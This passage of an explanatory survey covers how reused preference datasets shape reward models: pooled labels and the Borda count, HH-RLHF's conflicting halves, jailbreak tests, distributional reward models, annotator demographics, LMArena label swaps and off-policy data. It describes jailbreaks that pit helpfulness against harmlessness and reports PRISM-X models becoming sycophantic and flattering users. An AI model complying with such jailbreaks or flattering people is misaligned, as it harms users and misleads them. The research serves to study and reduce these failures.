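| A: a list of suitable tools | s against B, s against C | 2s |
| B: a refusal that explains the danger | 1 − s against A, all of them against C | 2 − s |
| C: a refusal with no explanation | 1 − s against A, none against B | 1 − s |

A comes first only if 2s is greater than 2 − s, which means that s, the helpfulness dataset's share of the combined data, must exceed two thirds. The helpfulness dataset therefore has to be more than twice as large as the other one.

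When s is 60%, most labels prefer A to B, but the reward model ranks B higher. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these proportions puts B about 0.3 points ahead:

| Comparison | Share of labels | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

A's two figures add up to 120% in both columns, as the derivation requires, but the model ranks A and B in the wrong order. This happens because B always beats C, which is nobody's favourite, and those wins raise B's total. If the data contained only A and B, A would come first with any share above one half. The winner therefore depends on which responses the original collectors included, as well as on the size of each dataset.

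The refusal ranks first here without anyone having made a decision about safety, though many developers would welcome the result. If a developer added another helpfulness dataset to improve ordinary conversation, s could rise above two thirds, and the list of tools would then rank above the refusal even though the mixture still contained every harmlessness label.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority need this information badly. The pooled labels would train the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of a response from comparisons alone, because a slight preference and a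 strong one produce the same label.

Annotators can also gain by voting tactically. In the example with s at 60%, the helpfulness annotators could make A win by falsely ranking C above B. A's total would stay at 1.2, while C's would rise to 1.0 and B's would fall to 0.8. Paid crowdworkers have little reason to do this, but it could be a problem in data from a public voting site.

Hidden context is harmless if it only adds random error in the same way to every response, because the reward model still ranks responses by their average value.

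Real datasets don't meet the theorem's conditions. Most prompts have only one or a few pairs of responses, and the reward model must generalize from similar text for the rest. The example's two-thirds threshold therefore won't generally apply to real mixtures. But the proportions of a mixture can still determine which side of a disagreement in the data the reward model learns, even if the developer never noticed the disagreement.

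### A test on HH-RLHF

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on the two halves of HH-RLHF, starting with the original labels. Reward models trained on both halves learned to score responses to red-teaming prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary requests by helpfulness, because the two kinds of prompt look quite different. This helps developers who merge datasets on different subjects, since the prompt can indicate which criterion applies.

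To study the conflict, the researchers had to remove this clue, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, so the new labels were fairly noisy.

They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had collected these jailbreaks in 2023 and argued that many work by putting helpfulness in conflict with harmlessness. One, for example, asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Each prompt came with a safe response and a jailbroken one, and the jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the jailbroken response higher.

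The reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the jailbroken response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at predicting which response people found more helpful. The model trained on both kinds of label predicted helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy, close to the helpfulness model's 72.6%, but it scored the jailbroken response higher 25.1% of the time.

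Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on competing objectives is a cause of jailbreaks. Their results make this plausible, but they measured the reward model's scores and did not train chatbots on them. They also altered the data to make the conflict as hard as possible to resolve, so the 25.1% jailbreak rate is not an estimate for HH-RLHF as published. Pooling the data also halved the jailbreak rate compared with using helpfulness labels alone.

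### Recording disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method called distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the predicted probability becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If annotators disagree about a kind of response, the model can fit their labels by giving it a large σ. Another version, called categorical, spreads the probability over ten fixed scores.

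The statistic r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains, indicates how much hidden context a dataset contains. With the first version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. Someone reusing a dataset could calculate r² before and after adding another, and a sharp fall would suggest that the new labels conflict with the old ones.

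The range also allows cautious scoring, which judges a response by the bottom of its range. Suppose a jailbroken response has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The jailbroken response has the higher mean, but it has a 1% chance of scoring below −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the safe response, so a chatbot trained on these lower figures would learn to refuse.

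Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, train a set of reward models, hoping that each group of annotators will agree with at least one of them. Their program starts with many random variants of a reward model and puts the labels in a random order. It discards the variants that get the first label wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on until one is left. If every remaining variant gets a label wrong, the program keeps them all. Repeating this with different orders produces survivors that satisfy different sets of labels. The program then makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again.

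They used the same jailbreak test, so the results are easy to compare. All the models in this table learned from both kinds of label:

| Method | Scoring | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean and deviation | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Distributional, mean and deviation | Cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
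| Distributional, categorical | Cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Set of reward models | Mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Set of reward models | Cautious | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Without cautious scoring, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, so the benefit comes from the scoring rule. The rule works here because harmlessness annotators were the ones who objected to the jailbroken responses. It would also lower the score of anything else people disagree about, including jokes and religious advice, which a developer might not want.

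Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also object that distributional learning handles each response separately, so it can't show whether the same group loses out every time. They accept that this matters less for a chatbot's single replies than for robots and other systems that act in a sequence of steps.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer who knows which criterion produced each label can train separate reward models and combine their scores explicitly. This simpler option is often available to someone who merges named datasets, because they know which dataset each pair came from. The source becomes hidden context only if they discard this information. More elaborate methods are most useful for disagreements within a single dataset, where there may be no record of who applied which rule.

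### What annotators rewarded in seven datasets

How much do real datasets conflict? Movva and colleagues looked for conflicts without deciding in advance which features of a response might matter. They studied LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments from SHP-2, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture behind Tulu 3, a family of open models. They removed non-English prompts and questions with a correct answer, such as those about mathematics or coding, and then followed three steps for each dataset:

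1. **Find the differences.** They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response in each pair from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct its input from a few active features. They allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair.
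2. **Describe them.** GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that matched the feature's activity.
3. **Relate them to the labels.** A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

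The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, and they don't need labels. The third shows which preferences the annotators expressed.

The descriptions capture much of what matters. Together, the features achieved about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance at predicting labels. Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down their reasons. The method did not use these reasons, but 60% of them matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. On HH-RLHF, the features achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement, so the findings about that dataset are the least complete.

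To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 fairly general features and had an AI model judge which response showed more of each, in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Annotators across the datasets generally preferred direct answers and structured formatting. But many other preferences reversed between datasets, often with Reddit and LMArena users on one side and annotators for HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. For example, LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature. Community Alignment annotators also didn't share Reddit users' preference for responses that took a critical stance.

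Perhaps the most important conflict for a reuser is about harmful requests, where PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture add to the contrast between HH-RLHF and LMArena. These figures come from each dataset's own features:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
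| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |

The requests also differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who pools PKU-SafeRLHF and LMArena will have strong labels both for and against refusing. Tulu 3 is already a mixture, so its modest +10 could easily hide larger disagreements between its sources.

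Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence a model in unexpected ways. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in early experiments when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences. Their reward models tended to pick up superficial cues, such as text format. They left this out of their main results because they hadn't studied it enough, but it is plausible. If half the labels reward jokes and half penalise them, jokes no longer help predict which response is preferred, and the model will rely more on features that still do.

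Conflicts of this kind probably affect a minority of the pairs in a typical mixture. Liu and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the pairs in their pool concern objective questions and that a similar share are not very controversial. Movva and colleagues removed questions with a correct answer, so they studied the data where people are most likely to disagree. A mixture for training a coding assistant may have few such conflicts.

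### The same instruction with different responses

PRISM and Community Alignment are particularly useful to compare because both gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values. But PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four responses reflecting different values.

In PRISM, the responses differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. An informative answer of several sentences was 44 points more likely to win than a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. On controversial topics, participants disliked both responses that declined to express any opinion and responses that asserted a firm one. In Community Alignment, the style was more consistent and the responses differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or a small budget, or whether they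 offered practical steps or a change of mindset. Its annotators therefore expressed preferences on subjects that PRISM had barely measured.

In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability made a response 34 points less likely to win. A reward model trained on Community Alignment and PRISM together would learn about sustainability almost entirely from those labels, with little from PRISM to offset them.

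A reward model could also learn to penalise sustainability in questions where it matters. Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability, but when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that it was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, one response to a request for help building a website began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

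The method finds correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any feature caused annotators' choices. A reward model can't separate causes from correlations either, since it learns whatever predicts the labels. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 points less likely to win. The crowdworkers may have just wanted a useful answer, but a model trained on their choices could learn never to express uncertainty.

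### Reversing a thousand votes

On LMArena, three of the five features with the largest effects were potentially unsafe, and refusing had the largest effect. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response usually refused a toxic request while the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Voters also penalized responses by 14 points for avoiding sexual descriptions, and this effect persisted after Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

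As a simple repair, they ranked the pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the top pairs. They then used the altered data to train a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B and tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained on the original data scored 8.9% on safety questions, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 swaps, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

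A thousand pairs is a tiny fraction of the roughly 240,000 votes in the two LMArena releases used, before filtering. But these votes all showed the same preference on the same kind of request, so flipping them reversed a clear pattern in the data.

The repaired model still answered more than half of the safety questions wrong. Liu and colleagues' best model trained only on their 26 million curated pairs scored 96.7% on the same questions. That model was larger and had far more data, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods, but it suggests that swapping labels in LMArena is no substitute for adding good safety data.

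The same swaps changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots, which depends on these votes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the chess-style Elo scores, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

When Movva and colleagues call the original votes "misaligned", they are judging what a model should refuse, and LMArena's voters evidently disagreed. Some of the pairs are debatable. In one, a user asked for an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, whose bloated belly and "juicy" memories of the other passengers imply that she ate them. One model refused because of the implied harm, and the voter preferred the other model's response, which wrote the scene. Many people would consider the scene harmless dark comedy, but swapping the labels trains the reward model to favour the refusal.

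Reusers may apply their own content rules to borrowed data. But once they swap the labels, the data no longer records what LMArena's visitors preferred, and anyone who receives a copy needs to know this. Deleting the pairs would be a smaller change, because it removes the voters' opinion without replacing it with the opposite one.

### Disagreement inside one dataset

Movva and colleagues also tried modeling how preferences differ between annotators instead of picking one side of each disagreement. They used Community Alignment, which gives each annotator an ID number and was the only one of the seven datasets with enough labels per person. Annotators disagreed most about formatting. On average, writing in prose instead of a list lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred prose, and an ordinary reward model would treat their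 labels as noise.

Movva and colleagues adjusted this one preference for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, and then predicted the rest of the person's choices. Accuracy improved by up to about one percentage point on a standard measure. The gain was small, but it came from a single feature, and they had deliberately chosen a low-risk one. They would be more cautious about personalising political content, which could show people only views they already hold.

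## Does it matter who the annotators were?

Annotators often disagree, but a disagreement changes a trained model only if it still shows once everyone's labels are pooled. Suppose that 60% of the annotators in a large group prefer response A to response B, and only 30% of those in a small group do. If the small group supplies a tenth of the labels, 57% of all labels favour A, and a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on them would score A 0.28 higher than B. Without the small group, those figures would be 60% and 0.41. A ranks first in both cases, and B would rank first only if the small group supplied more than a third of the labels.

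So annotators can differ a great deal while the model barely changes. But members of the small group still mostly get the response they like less. There is plenty of evidence that annotators differ, but much less on whether their differences affect the model.

### Who labelled the main datasets

Anthropic recruited the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays per task, and Upwork, which makes it easy to pay by the hour. It tried to keep everyone's pay well above California's minimum wage. It used US-based workers on Mechanical Turk because spot checks suggested that the international pool produced considerably worse data, though it never studied this systematically. It chose its regular workers for the quality of their writing rather than their labels, guessing that people who wrote interesting conversations would also judge responses well.

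A survey covered 28 of the regulars and 115 of the other crowdworkers, 143 in total, which probably explains why later papers credit HH-RLHF to either 143 or 115 people. Of the 115, who mainly did red-teaming, 82% were white and 9% were Black. The published results also cover gender, age, education, sexual orientation and disability, but not religion or politics, which is a pity because so many red-teaming prompts were about Muslims and Jews.

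Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a very different team of annotators in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Most were from outside the US, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and 17 thought the pay was fair. The survey was so small that the 22% who were Filipino were only about four people.

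The team varied more in nationality than in judgement, because OpenAI screened applicants with a test. It looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses. Instructions can also offset some of annotators' assumptions. For the final evaluations, OpenAI reminded its annotators that "the president" need not mean the US president.

PRISM's organisers recruited for variety through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same people, reports that the original study matched samples of 300 people in both the UK and the US to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. These averaged about 27 people each, too few to tell us much about any one country. The full sample still leans towards white, Western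 and English-speaking people.

The age figures for PRISM in this table come from a comparison that Kirk and colleagues made in the original PRISM paper:

| Dataset | Recruitment | Where annotators came from | Under 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, regulars | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Mostly US | 46% |
| HH-RLHF, others | Mechanical Turk | US | 25% |
| InstructGPT | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 74% |
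| PRISM | Prolific, with quotas | 75 countries | 50% |
| Community Alignment | Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Balanced by age |

Zhang and colleagues list OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote and rated, and HH-RLHF among the datasets with unrepresentative annotators. SHP's annotators are even harder to assess, because Reddit's vote totals don't include the voters' ages or countries.

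Even a good survey of annotators may be of limited use if its answers can't be matched to their labels. Anthropic's was anonymous, so nobody can check whether, say, older crowdworkers judged harm differently. PRISM links every rating to a participant's profile, which makes that kind of check possible.

### Testing a reward model on new annotators

A reward model that had only learned its annotators' habits should do much worse at predicting other people's choices. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by dividing their annotators into five groups. They trained a reward model on the labels from four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was left out once.

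The reward models predicted the choices of annotators left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels they were trained on. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over chance. They also had little room to improve, because the annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

OpenAI then hired new annotators who had not taken the screening test. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened annotators did, so the screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform team.

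This should reassure anyone who plans to hire more people from the same agencies, but it is weaker evidence about a different population. Each of the five groups had only about eight people, and everyone had passed the same test and followed the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues don't mention sorting them by nationality or age, so the groups probably had a similar mix of people. The newcomers also came from the same agencies. They were comparing InstructGPT with a model that often failed to follow instructions, so people with very different values could agree on which was better.

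The prompts also gave annotators few chances to disagree about values. Only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on questions that divide people. Their result is still decent evidence that a reuser can worry less about who the annotators were when the task is drafting emails or summarising articles.

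### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with opinion surveys on questions that divide people. Three of the models came from OpenAssistant, and the others were Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling and UltraRM. The main survey dataset, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups.

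A reward model doesn't answer surveys, so Elle had each one score every possible answer to a question. A standard formula called softmax then turned the scores into percentages, as if the reward model were a population with its own spread of opinion. Elle compared these percentages with each group's real answers:

alignment = the average, over all questions, of 1 − distance / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. The distance is the least movement needed to turn one set of percentages into the other, counting a move between neighbouring answers as one step. Alignment ranges from 0, the worst possible match, to 1, a perfect match.

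Suppose the possible answers are "good", "neutral" and "bad", and a reward model scores them 0.7, 0 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

| | Good | Neutral | Bad | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 50% | 25% | 25% | | |
| Group 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Group 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

To match Group 2, a quarter of the answers would have to move two steps, from "good" to "bad", so the distance is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The reward model is closer to Group 1.

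Elle then ranked the 60 groups by their alignment with each reward model. The rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. They were most similar for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.8), less similar for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.3), and almost unrelated for US citizenship (0.05). The models were most aligned with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and least aligned with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

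Alignment depended much more on the reward model than on the group. Elle also measured alignment on PRISM, using a different distance measure because the answers there have no natural order. Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two OpenAssistant models based on Pythia. Switching reward models can therefore improve alignment with everyone, but it is unlikely to change which groups are matched best.

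Telling the reward model about the user doesn't help much either. Elle tried three ways of adding a demographic description to the prompt, such as asking the model to answer as a woman. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the description.

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that reward models favour certain groups because annotators came from those groups. The annotators in Anthropic's and OpenAI's surveys mostly had degrees, while the reward models were closest to people with less education. In addition, UltraRM and Starling learned wholly or partly from AI labels.

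Part of the pattern could come from how alignment is measured. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, softmax produces nearly equal percentages. The reward model will then closely match groups whose members are spread evenly across the answers and poorly match groups with strong, shared views, whatever it has learned about their opinions. This might help explain why people with more extreme politics ranked so low, and why several reward models produced similar rankings. The size of the gaps between scores also affects the level of alignment, so some of the difference between Beaver and Pythia may have little to do with opinions.

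### Annotators or the base model?

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, the base model, on preference pairs. The base model already reflects opinions in the enormous amount of text it was trained on. To find out whether a reward model's values come from the annotators or the base model, researchers have to hold one fixed and vary the other.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the base model, starting with 10 leading reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study that used this method, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer,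 trained on the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest.

To measure the difference more carefully, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as success and ability, or with "communion", such as family and friendship. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference before being turned into reward models. The difference was one of degree, since both families had more communion words than agency words in their top ten.

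They then trained their own reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but with 77,000 pairs it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially, and even that didn't close the gap between either model and Qwen, a third base model. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

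Christian and colleagues therefore show that the base model can shape a reward model's values even when the annotators stay the same. This fits Elle's finding that the choice of reward model matters so much. It does less to explain why Elle's seven models ranked the groups similarly, because different base models should produce different rankings. The similarity could come from web text the base models shared, from overlapping preference data or from the measure.

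Christian and colleagues didn't vary the annotators, so their experiment can't show how much the choice of annotators matters. Testing that would require training the same base model on the same response pairs several times, each time with labels from a different group. Community Alignment would be a good dataset to start with, because at least 10 people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses.

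The size of a borrowed dataset also matters. Training on a few thousand pairs about moral questions may leave the base model's values mostly unchanged. An odd preference in the reward model could then come from the base model, and replacing the annotators could be expensive without fixing it.

### Do individual differences change the trained model?

PRISM-X is the closest thing to a direct test of whether it helps to know who gave each label. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

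- **Original:** Llama 3.1 8B, with only Meta's own training.
- **Pooled:** the same model after ordinary DPO on everybody's PRISM labels.
- **Personalised:** the same model after a form of DPO that also learns a code for each participant. The code works like ten extra words in front of the prompt.
- **Described:** a Llama model with no further training, whose prompt described the participant. Some descriptions gave only demographics, and others added a summary of the person's preferences and past conversations.

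Participants chose their favourite from the four opening responses, then continued all four conversations and rated each model from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chosen as best opening response | Rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Described | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's pooled labels improved ratings about three quarters as much as personalised training did. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, there was no clear difference between the two. Knowing who gave each label therefore helped somewhat, but most of the benefit came from shared preferences.

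One of those shared preferences was for longer responses. The two fine-tuned models' opening responses averaged about 355 characters, against 306 for the original model's. With every extra 100 characters, the odds that a participant would choose a response rose by 57%. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much of its lead but the personalised model kept a significant one, so identity may matter a little more than it appears to from the table.

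The fine-tuned models also became more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people too readily, and did more to build a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded both behaviors. A more representative group of annotators wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since people from many countries seem to like being flattered.

The described models did worst, and worst of all when the description contained only demographics. Their responses were also the shortest, which accounts for much of their poor performance, but the result does not support the idea that a person's age, gender and job predict well what they want from a chatbot.

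This experiment could be expected to show a small effect of identity, because PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person from which to learn their tastes, and its responses varied little in the values they expressed. All the participants had also contributed to the pooled labels. A reuser's customers usually haven't, and they may differ from the annotators in ways that PRISM-X couldn't detect.

### Using labels in other countries and languages

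If a developer in Brazil reuses American preference labels, some Brazilians will surely disagree with them, but so will many Americans. In a survey separate from the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues and the polling company YouGov questioned nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Professional translators translated 60 everyday prompts and their responses into the local languages, and each person chose their favourite responses to 20 of the prompts.

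Zhang and colleagues used AI to generate three responses to each prompt, then curated them by hand so that they differed in values. In 70% of the sets, the responses differed along one of two dimensions that explain much of the variation in values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations. Hiring local annotators won't produce a single set of local preferences, because people within a country differ in what they prefer.

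Language models' usual responses varied much less than people's choices. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. That range covered only 41% of people's scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

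This uniformity also limits what a reuser can learn by translating an English dataset and having local annotators relabel it. With ordinary sampling, a set of four responses included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models, and one with survival values 30% of the time. Asking one model for deliberately different responses, as Community Alignment did, raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

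Translation also relies on measurement invariance, the assumption that a choice between two responses measures the same thing in both languages. For example, a polite refusal in English might seem cold in Portuguese, and the original label would then be a poor guide to Portuguese speakers' preferences.

Some skills carry over between languages. At least 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Someone reusing a dataset can reasonably hope that its labels for following instructions will be useful in other languages too. But following an instruction in Hindi is much easier than advising on a family dispute in a way that Hindi speakers would find sensible.

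Developers who can't recruit the annotators they need might have an AI model play them. Kirk and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and stated preferences, and asking it to rank the four models from the participant's real conversations. Across all participants, its rankings closely matched the human ones, although it swapped the top two models. But it identified an individual's favourite only 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o had to hold the conversations itself, it identified the favourite only 32% of the time. A developer who checked only the averages would miss how poorly it predicted individual preferences.

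## Do preference labels go out of date?

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF before ChatGPT existed, and developers still train on it. Since then, better models have replaced the ones that wrote its responses, Anthropic has revised its view of what a good refusal looks like, and the crowdworkers may have changed their minds too. These changes don't always affect the same labels. If an annotator in 2022 preferred a correct sum to a wrong one, the label is still right, but a model that no longer gets such sums wrong will learn little from it. A label that favours an evasive refusal can become wrong when a developer rewrites its content rules, even if the responses are recent.

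### Newer models and older responses

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training the "policy". Preference pairs are on-policy if that model or a closely related one wrote the responses, and off-policy otherwise. Whether pairs are on-policy depends on who is using them as well as on their age. HH-RLHF was roughly on-policy for Anthropic, whose models wrote the responses, but it has been off-policy for almost everyone who has reused it since its release. A developer's own pairs also become off-policy when the developer switches to a new model.

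A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores a kind of response that was missing from its training pairs, and a newer model may write many such responses. Suppose the models behind an old dataset wrote fluently when their answers were right and rambled when they were wrong. A reward model could fit the labels well just by rewarding fluency. A newer model is fluent whether it is right or wrong, so the same reward model would score its true and false answers about equally.

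*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that the kind of mistake matters when reward models are tested on factual errors. The reward models were worse at spotting mistakes that models had made by themselves than subtle mistakes that models had been told to insert.

With DPO, old responses can waste training, because making the rejected response less probable changes little if the model would hardly ever have written anything like it. Some failures have become rare. When Malik and colleagues needed bad answers for their safety questions, the vast majority of recent models handled the requests properly, so the researchers had to add deliberately unsafe models and simple jailbreaks to get enough failures. A current model probably wouldn't make many of the mistakes in HH-RLHF's harmlessness half, where even the chosen response often fails to answer.

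### Borrowed pairs against a model's own

Experiments from 2025 give only mixed support to these arguments for always generating fresh pairs with the developer's own model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained five models with DPO, either on UltraFeedback's responses or on the model's own responses to the same prompts. PairRM, a small model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, labelled both sets, so only the responses differed.

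They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers from a version of GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for length. The last column of this table shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own responses to UltraFeedback's before any training:

| Model | Score before | After borrowed pairs | After its own pairs | Own response preferred |
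|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22% |

Llama-3, which Meta had already tuned thoroughly, gained three times as much from preference pairs made from its own responses as from pairs from other sources. Zephyr, which had only been trained to imitate example conversations, gained more than twice as much from the other sources' pairs as from its own. Phi-2 and Qwen got worse when trained on their own responses. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so its own pairs mostly compare one poor response with another.

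An old public dataset can be useful for the first round of training even if it is less useful for later rounds. After Zephyr had trained for one round on borrowed preference pairs, a second round on borrowed pairs added only 3.0 points, whereas a second round on its own pairs added 12.5. Training on borrowed pairs and then its own brought Zephyr to 33.3, compared with 19.2 after two rounds on its own pairs.

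Sun and colleagues think that a model needs varied preference pairs at first and high-quality ones later. To test this, they also trained Zephyr on pairs from Llama-3, which were better on average than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from the Llama-3 pairs and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. In the second round, after Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback, it gained 8.6 points from the Llama-3 pairs and 3.0 from UltraFeedback's.

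They recommend the comparison in the table's last column as a quick check before training. If the preference model scores the borrowed responses higher more than half the time, the developer should train on those. The check identified the better source for all five models at the start. It failed once later, after Zephyr had trained on its own pairs. Zephyr's responses were winning 58% of comparisons, but borrowed pairs still helped it more.

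### Pairs from a stronger model

UltraFeedback's responses date from 2023, and several of the models that wrote them were weak even then. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used responses from a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B. For each prompt, they collected five responses from Qwen and five from the model they were training. They scored the responses with a reward model and paired each source's best response with its worst.

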